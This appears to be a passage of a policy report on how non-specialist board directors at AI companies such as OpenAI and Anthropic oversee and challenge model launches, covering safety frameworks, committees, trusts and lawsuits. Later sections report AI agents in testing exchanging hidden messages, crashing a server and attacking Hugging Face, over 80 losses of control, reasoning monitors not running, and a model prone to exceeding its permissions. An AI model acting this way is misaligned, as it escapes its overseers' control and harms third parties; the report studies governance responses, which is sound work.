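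Legal caution can even make the minutes less useful. A cautious company secretary would prefer to record only that the committee discussed safety, because that protects everyone who was there. Minutes showing that one director thought the tests were too weak, and that the others voted to launch anyway, would help shareholders sue if the model later caused harm.

The Star ruling also seems to reward ignorance, since the court cleared the people who knew least. Delaware's first ground for liability limits this incentive, because directors can be liable if they avoid bad news by having no reporting system. But they could still hope that their reporting system produces only mild warnings.

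Liability for executives looks more promising. Star's executives had to tell the board about serious risks, and in 2023 the Court of Chancery confirmed in a case about McDonald's that officers of Delaware companies also have a duty of oversight. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive may keep a problem from a strict board. A personal legal duty makes staying silent riskier for the executive, and it gives a head of safety a reason to insist on speaking to the directors. However, the obvious way for executives to protect themselves is to send the board everything, and the judge in the Star case complained about this kind of "data dump".

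These rulings don show how boards behaved afterwards, and directors may not much fear settlements that insurers pay. Liability is probably good at getting safety reports to directors but bad at making directors challenge them. Courts are reluctant to judge whether a launch was wise, so directors who listen to a warning and approve the launch anyway will rarely be liable if they acted in good faith.

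A board can still use its minutes to help directors challenge technical decisions. Before a launch, it could record each unanswered question, who promised to answer it and by what date, and whether the launch would wait for the answer. A director could read those entries out at the next meeting.

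## What AI companies' own documents give their boards

AI laws mostly leave companies to decide what their directors do, so a director's power depends largely on rules that the company wrote or negotiated. These include its safety framework, its charter and, at OpenAI, agreements with two state attorneys general. A director who might want to challenge a launch should read them early, because they determine whether anyone has to tell the board about it and whether the board can say no.

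### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

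The gap was widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who is informed. A company combining the best practices would have scored 75% there, but the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, even combining the best practices would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to develop ways of analysing AI risk. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because companies can write down who can stop a launch without any new research.

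Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score was also zero for having an executive in charge of risk, similar to a bank's chief risk officer, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company whose directors questioned managers hard every week but never documented the practice would get nothing for it. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they admit that the scoring involved judgement. Written rules still matter to a director, because unwritten customs tend to be dropped when somebody important wants to break them.

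The study is also a year old. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its framework and OpenAI has added a second one. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification when revising them.

### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pledges to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) goes through clause by clause. The most important ones for technical challenge are these:

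- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's, and oversees how the company develops and releases models safely.
- The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the meetings of the company's board.
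- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can't consider shareholders' financial interests.

The rule about the mission addresses the problem with the bank's bet, which directors serving shareholders had a reason to approve even though it lost money overall. An OpenAI director who wants to delay a launch doesn't have to show that the delay will benefit shareholders. This is unusual and probably the most valuable of the concessions.

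The committee's stopping power also looks strong. Fortune (2026) describes it as a veto, and the committee's chair, the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. But OpenAI has not explained what counts as "safety and security", or published the contract behind the approval right or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The wording of these documents matters because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to halt. Whether the committee could have stopped the tests depends on documents that only OpenAI and a few officials have seen.

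A second weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but directors seldom vote to remove themselves. If the SSC wanted to halt a launch that the company's board supported, every SSC member except Kolter would be opposing a board they sat on. The agreements required that by late October 2026 the Foundation have a second director who sits only on its board, and in September OpenAI had not yet named one. Each of the two directors it had added in July joined both boards and runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

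One advantage of the overlap is that directors who have seen the safety evidence are present when the company discusses its business plans. Kolter's right to observe gives him some of the same benefit. If he hears that the sales team has promised customers a model by March, he can ask in January what tests remain.

The committee seems short of help. Its members are part-time. The company must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties from the chief compliance officer of the company they oversee and from outside lawyers.

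The attorneys general could provide some of the outside pressure that British nuclear committees get from their regulator. They meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. However, Not For Private Gain lists no commitment that requires OpenAI to tell the attorneys general when it resists the committee's advice. Meeting such a requirement would take only an occasional letter.

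### A weaker framework with more legal force

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't mention that the SSC can halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. Under the older framework, OpenAI would stop developing a model once it reached a critical level of ability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research. The newer one leaves this out. The older framework applies to models staff use inside the company, while the newer one mostly covers released models. The newer framework also drops the internal advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards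 are good enough.

Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so its reading of OpenAI's documents is probably severe. The older framework also remains in force, so OpenAI hasn't formally abandoned any of these promises. But California can penalise the company for breaking the newer framework, which gives the stronger promises in the older one less legal force than the weaker ones that replaced them. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less, and a competent lawyer would have advised OpenAI to do so. Directors should therefore ask managers which framework a launch has to satisfy, and insist on the stricter one where they differ.

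### At Anthropic, the executives decide first

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first and then inform the board. They send the same papers, including the staff's criticisms, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Few directors in any industry have a right to read staff criticisms of a paper.

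The trust, like the board, has to approve a report only when the argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Requiring approval in those cases makes sense, because if each company excuses its own risks by pointing to its rivals, standards could fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them. Stelling and colleagues also warn about this.

Other risky decisions don't need approval, though. If the executives concluded that a model was dangerous but that its benefits justified the danger, they could go ahead and tell the board afterwards, as long as they didn't rely much on the comparison with rivals. They also have final say over the report, so they largely control how much it seems to rely on that comparison. Managers of a British nuclear site have a similar incentive to get a committee's advice recorded as only a point for consideration. Anthropic's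 directors could close the gap by deciding for themselves each time whether the comparison played a major role.

Timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. The report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched the day after that date might not appear in a report for seven months. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't expressly require anyone to send it to the board. Executives may well brief the directors before a launch, but the policy doesn't oblige them to, and much of what the directors are entitled to read concerns models that customers are already using.

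Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for the board to approve the tests in advance. The company dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That is a fair objection to having directors approve individual tests, which most of them couldn't judge anyway. But they could still approve in advance what kind of result would stop a launch, since that needn't change whenever somebody improves a test.

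### Outside reviews and moving thresholds

The board's main formal power under the policy is to approve changes to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the board consults the trust before approving them. Between February and July 2026, the company issued a new version about every five weeks.

Some of these changes were minor, but one in July shows why a director should read them closely. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes dramatically faster for reasons that probably include automation. In the July version, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, so that overall progress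 stayed constant. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that the two effects might continue to cancel out.

That is a reasonable argument, but changing the threshold's definition can postpone an outside review. The review becomes compulsory once a model crosses the threshold, if the public version of the Risk Report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. JPMorgan's traders halved their reported risk by changing a model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had a similar motive, but its directors needed to ask whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

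Below the threshold, the trust can order an outside review at any time, a power it gained in April 2026. It also has to approve the reviewers, while the company only consults the board about them. The rules on who can be a reviewer are good. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies, and it may publish its concerns if it leaves out confidential details. But on Anthropic's timetable, the review may reach directors 37 days after the report. The trust could instead ask for an early review of one section.

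Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having such an officer, by far the highest score among the twelve companies. Directors have reason to welcome the post, but the combination of duties is awkward because the officer is often reporting on their own decisions. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and the board must hear promptly about any justified complaint that involves a material safety risk.

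### The trust, the founders and the seventh director

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit even on questions of safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the two conflict.

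Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but details in the company's share-offering documents make that majority less secure than it sounds. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can't take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

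Neither side has four seats of its own. If the trust's three directors want to stop a launch and the three whom the founders chose want it to go ahead, the seventh director decides. If the trust and the nominating committee had failed to agree on anyone for the seventh seat, it would be empty and the vote would be tied. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the rules before the share offering, the chief executive broke ties, and under the scaling policy he would already have approved the launch.

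The trust was stronger before the offering, when it could fill four seats outright, although one was vacant in October. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the offering document and finds that the first gave the founders no special share. A later draft added one that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the company sells. If the seven founders can't agree how to use the special share, it follows the votes of the other shareholders.

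The founders' share may also protect the company's mission, because it stops outside investors from electing directors who care only about profit. Its effect on safety depends on the founders, and it doesn't help a director trying to challenge them.

Even a secure majority would be a clumsy way to stop a launch. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, notes that it also can't determine directors' or managers' day-to-day decisions. If it disagreed with them, it would have to go to the effort of removing directors. It might not be able to remove enough, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

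The trust's position isn't permanent either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement isn't public, but loops presumes that it also lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Trustees who know this will probably save their power for a dispute in which many employees support them.

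Anthropic's trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. In August 2026, the trustee and former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. The trust then had three members instead of its usual five. A trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on the company, though nobody has suggested that Cuéllar did. Banning trustees from joining the company for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of that incentive.

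### A safety committee without AI specialists

The October 2026 filing also named a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust, so they don't owe their seats to the founders.

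Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI specialist, so they are good examples of the directors this report covers. Narasimhan comes from an industry where an outside committee can recommend stopping a trial that a company spent years preparing, and the company normally follows the recommendation. He may find it odd that AI companies have no such committee. Liddell has worked in a place where busy people make decisions from other people's summaries.

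The July 2026 version of the scaling policy sends Risk Reports to the whole board and doesn't mention a safety committee. If the committee is to do more than read the reports a little more carefully than other directors, the next version should assign it a responsibility, such as approving launches of significantly more capable models.

The committee will also work under a board chair who is an executive. Daniela Amodei is both chair and Anthropic's president, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She is also the chief executive's sister and sits on the nominating committee. The US bank rule would bar her from chairing a risk committee, both because she is an executive and because she is the chief executive's sister. An independent chair for Anthropic's safety committee therefore matters more than it would if the board's own chair were independent.

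### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers offer directors less in writing. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft mentioned a role similar to a chief risk officer but didn't describe it in detail, and they identified no such role at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Most of the twelve companies also described important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and a director can't hold anyone to that wording.

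Challenging AI risk decisions is also harder for boards that oversee many other businesses. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so the directors legally responsible for its models also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and much else. Microsoft's directors have a similarly broad job. A board like that could easily spend only ten minutes a quarter on frontier AI safety, so it needs a specialised committee more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's board does.

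Weinberg and Pau note that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of the shares. A director who won an argument about a launch could therefore still lose their seat at the next election. A safety committee at Meta would need protection against this, perhaps a duty to publish its reasons whenever a member left early.

### Who decides, who hears and who can stop

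OpenAI and Anthropic have given their boards different kinds of power.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Senior leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who is told | The SSC, part of the Foundation's board | The board and the trust |
| When | No published deadline | Promptly after the executives approve a Risk Report, every three to six months |
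| When directors must approve | Actions on "safety and security", which OpenAI hasn't defined publicly | When comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Who can stop a release | The SSC | The board, by majority vote; the trust can withhold approval when comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission only | The mission, shareholders and people the company affects |

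OpenAI's rules are stronger than Anthropic's on stopping a launch, because its committee can halt a release. But no public document guarantees that the committee will see the evidence that would lead it to do so. Anthropic's rules are clearer about what directors will receive, so its directors know that they will see the staff's criticisms and when they will see them.

The size of the power matters too. Halting one release is a limited step that a committee can reverse a week later if the tests come out well. Replacing directors is drastic, so Anthropic's trust would need to be very sure before it tried. Fortune reports on a paper arguing that guardians can damage the mission they exist to protect, with the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 as the example. That seems a better argument against giving guardians only drastic powers than against having guardians. Anthropic could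 give its safety committee a right to delay a launch by two weeks, which would be much easier to use than the trust's power over the board.

### The case for an internal auditor

A director with all these rights would still need to know whether the company does what its documents promise. Internal auditors' job is to check this. Stelling and colleagues argue that in other hazardous industries, such independent checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that AI companies may need them more as models improve and competition grows.

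Auditors are useful to non-specialist directors because many of their findings are about facts. Judging whether a safeguard is good enough may take years of training, but checking whether it exists is simpler. Suppose managers report 40 safeguards as complete, but four aren't. An auditor who properly checks ten at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one of the four, and checking 20 raises the chance to about 95%. A director can act on the result without knowing how the safeguards work.

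Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by regularly reviewing its own implementation of the policy and commissioning an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe, and the policy doesn't state that the reviewer reports to the board. An annual review helps, but an auditor who works at the company all year will learn which logs to ask for and which teams regularly fall behind.

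Some auditors would have to understand the research, so a company might need to borrow researchers for a year at a time, which risks having them audit their friends. Auditors could also produce more paperwork for directors who already have too much. Bank risk committees show that this can happen, so a board should ask for a page listing what is missing, and for the full report only when something on the page looks bad.

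The most serious objection is that internal auditors depend on the company for their living. BP's auditors found serious faults at its refineries, but their reports went mainly to the refineries' own managers. The board's safety committee should therefore appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and have sole power to dismiss them.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, so a team of ten would be about 0.2% of its staff, and cost is a weak reason not to have one. The team could start by checking whether Anthropic has kept its promise to follow the safeguards it describes in each Risk Report or disclose where it hasn't.

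## What AI company boards have done, 2022 to 2026

AI companies don't publish their boards' minutes, so outsiders have little evidence of whether directors ever changed a decision about an AI model. Most of that evidence concerns OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission. When the case came to trial in spring 2026, the jury heard sworn testimony from past and present directors. People are usually more careful under oath than in a press release, but the lawyers on each side asked about whatever helped their client.

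### What directors said they weren't told

In 2022 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, an arrangement meant to resist pressure from investors. Natasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the arrangement. But it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. She spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and concerns that OpenAI's senior leaders had expressed.

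Helen Toner, another director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular, so managers may not have thought the launch worth the board's attention. Directors can avoid this by deciding in advance which launches they want to hear about, rather than leaving managers to judge which ones are important.

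Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer, whose role wasn't to establish what had happened, assumed that Molo was right and said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

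A lawyer for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, then tried to discredit Schizer for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to judge what a board is responsible for. He seems right in this case. A director would have needed expertise to judge whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe, but could have found out whether it had been reviewed by asking to see the review.

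By the directors' account, getting information late limited them far more than any lack of judgment. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, so the board had more technical knowledge than most. They also had some independence from Altman, since senior staff told them things he didn't. But a director who learns about a launch from social media is too late to influence the decision.

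### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) recounts that he was back in the job five days later and that several directors who had opposed him left the board. McCauley and Toner were among them.

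OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a board that has formal authority and knows what it wants prevails. The theory doesn't account for employees leaving. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board brought Altman back and stepped down, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. The directors could have kept control of the nonprofit, but they would have had very few employees left to oversee.

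McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Whether or not those reports were accurate, the board had given employees almost no information with which to judge that claim. It had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, so staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met.

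OpenAI gives a different account of the episode. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal. It also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman said he had believed that one director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the disagreement with more care.

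The two accounts can be reconciled, since the directors may have had no particular product in mind and still have concluded that they couldn't oversee safety through someone they didn't trust. The criticism of their haste is harder to answer. Toner has said that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Perhaps he would have, but the secrecy also left them without support from staff or investors when they needed it.

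Unlike the boards in the accident inquiries, this board tried to use its power. Its power to stop the company turned out to be weak, although staff would probably not have threatened to resign over a short delay to GPT-4 Turbo.

The dismissal also made investors wary of directors with this much power. In a letter to California's attorney general in May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that this fits poorly with earlier reporting that one of those rounds attracted more money than the company wanted. OpenAI also had a reason to exaggerate, because it was asking for permission to restructure.

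Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. So after the crisis the board was probably more acceptable to investors and less able to judge technical evidence for itself.

### A committee that asks for delays

Six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced that its members would be board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and that it would make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the following month. The other members had very little leverage, because the committee could only make recommendations and Altman was helping to review his own company.

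That September Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The committee has since gained the power to halt a release. Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best evidence so far that it has affected launches. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that models had been delayed many other times while it waited for information it had requested before its final review. Asked how the company had reacted when the committee used its authority, he said there had been no pushback, as quoted by Not For Private Gain.

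The requests for data are probably more useful to a non-specialist than the formal delays. A director who asks for a missing test result only has to point out that it is missing, whereas proposing to stop a launch means arguing that the model might be dangerous, against people who know it better. If the review can't finish without the answer, the launch waits, and it is up to managers to end the delay. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed board withholds approval in much the same way.

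OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether anything about them changed in the meantime. Kolter's testimony could describe a three-day delay so that staff could finish a report or a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. He was also testifying in a case where it suited OpenAI to show that its nonprofit was in charge, although lying would have been a crime.

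The absence of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much. The chairs of bank risk committees rarely disagreed with managers either, and that was equally hard to interpret. Kolter is a specialist in machine learning, so his testimony doesn't show whether Nakasone or Seligman could have obtained the same delays without him.

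Despite those reservations, the committee appears to have met all four conditions at least twice. It knew about the launch beforehand, noticed something wrong or missing, and held the model back. Independence is the least certain of the four, because the committee got at least some of its information from the company.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Kolter was describing how the committee reviews releases. On the day he testified, trouble was starting in a part of the company where nobody was about to release anything. OpenAI was testing models in what were supposed to be closed environments, and groups of AI agents running on those models began to exchange messages that they shouldn't have been able to exchange. In July some of them attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

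| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start using an improvised message board. A team notices it that month but doesn't understand what it means | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a hacking test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Nothing |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and staff repair it | Nothing |
| 7 July | The company resumes its hacking tests | Nothing |
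| A weekend in July | About 700 agents take part in the attack, unnoticed by the company | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet realised that its models are responsible | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI has traced the attack to its models | OpenAI discloses this |

Ten weeks passed between the first messages and OpenAI's disclosure. In May the staff didn't understand what they had found, so they could have told a director little. By 27 June they had connected the activity to a particular test and decided to let it continue. The restart on 7 July was the best opportunity for technical challenge. It was a definite decision, made three days after a visible failure, and a director with no technical training could have asked what had caused the crash and what had changed since.

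It isn't publicly known whether any director heard about the problem in time to ask about it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hadn't disclosed as of September whether it had told the SSC about the earlier failures or whether the committee had played any part in the decisions. The committee should have been able to find out through the regular reports and contact with safety staff that OpenAI promised it in 2024.

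Regular reports can still be too slow. If an engineer had raised a formal concern on 27 June, California's law would have required directors to receive it at the next quarterly update. Hugging Face's announcement came 19 days later, so the chance of an update before then was about 19 in 91, or 21%. With monthly meetings, it would have been 63%. Directors actually had less time than this, because the attack came before the announcement.

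OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". One employee admitted that related incidents had been "happening for a while". A non-specialist could have acted on either fact, and an internal auditor could have checked whether the monitors were running.

In fairness to the committee, no release was due, and its part-time members have no known staff. Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that he doesn't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That criticism may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a narrower question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. But his remark is consistent with a committee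 that reviews only what the company brings it.

OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. The company published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the agents' behaviour the same day. Neither replaces an inquiry into what the directors knew. The SSC is poorly placed to lead one because it would have to examine whether its own oversight had failed.

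On the most charitable reading, nobody told the committee in time, so it never had the chance to use its judgment or its power to stop the tests. If somebody did tell it in June or early July, the failure is much worse, because the tests went ahead anyway.

### Eighty incidents and a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling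 its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it is cooperating. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into systems they shouldn't have entered. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they include more than attacks on other companies.

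If the figure is right, part-time directors could hardly have kept up without help. Spending 15 minutes on each of 80 incidents would take 20 hours, while six three-hour meetings a year provide only 18 hours for all business. The SSC could have asked for a one-page monthly count of incidents by severity and spent its time on the worst few. But if employees were afraid to speak up, that count might have been too low.

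California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are supposed to oversee safety at OpenAI, as well as the company itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two together would owe up to $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations in other ways, and the state also wants it to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The documents that the state can demand may be the most useful result for anyone who wants to know what the SSC was told.

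OpenAI's own reporting could answer the question sooner. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the SSC delayed models, how the committee learned of incidents and what resources it has. But *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a governance scholar's article in The Conversation, points out that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the good and harm the company does, so the directors could leave out their own part in the year's worst incident.

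### A specialist who expects the worst

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded a research centre on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

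In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that the numbers were only a rough personal belief. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he expects the risk to rise to roughly 6% a year in the second and third years.

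His appointment clearly improves the committee's judgment and gives the other members the kind of sincere dissenter that Nemeth found more useful than a devil's advocate. The danger is that the other members will leave the subject to him and Kolter, who would still need their votes.

Christiano is less clearly independent. He once worked for OpenAI and helped invent a method it relies on, so he may share some of its researchers' assumptions. But he has stated his views publicly, so it would be awkward for him to go quiet. He also has some informal power to stop a launch, though he can use it only once. If he resigned in protest, OpenAI would have to explain why a director who feared a catastrophe had given up on its safety committee.

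The appointment also gave the Foundation its second director who doesn't sit on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline in its agreements. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under those agreements, calls this the "bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. It also describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's first members. A supplier does better when its customer grows, so a director who owns shares in one has a financial interest in that growth. This doesn't mean the director will approve unsafe models, but the committee needs members who have nothing to lose if growth slows.

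Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The standard is sensible, but the SSC doesn't yet meet it. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. After each review, the committee could publish a short statement naming the model and saying how long the review took and whether the committee had asked for changes, without revealing anything useful to competitors.

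### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

Nineteen days after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No public evidence shows that Christiano influenced this. The company announced the decision, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained it. In November, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had held the model back, and it hasn't named the people who made the decision. The company's general description of the process gives the SSC oversight of such judgments, which could mean anything from a phone call to a vote.

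A non-specialist can follow the trade-off behind GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than its predecessors. A model that keeps trying is worth more to customers but is also more likely to do something they didn't authorise.

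Directors could also have asked how the bar applied to earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI itself had rated the model's hacking ability as critical. There may be a good reason GPT-6 Astra met the bar and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't, such as better safeguards around the earlier model. The SSC has the final say on releases, so its members should have been able to state it.

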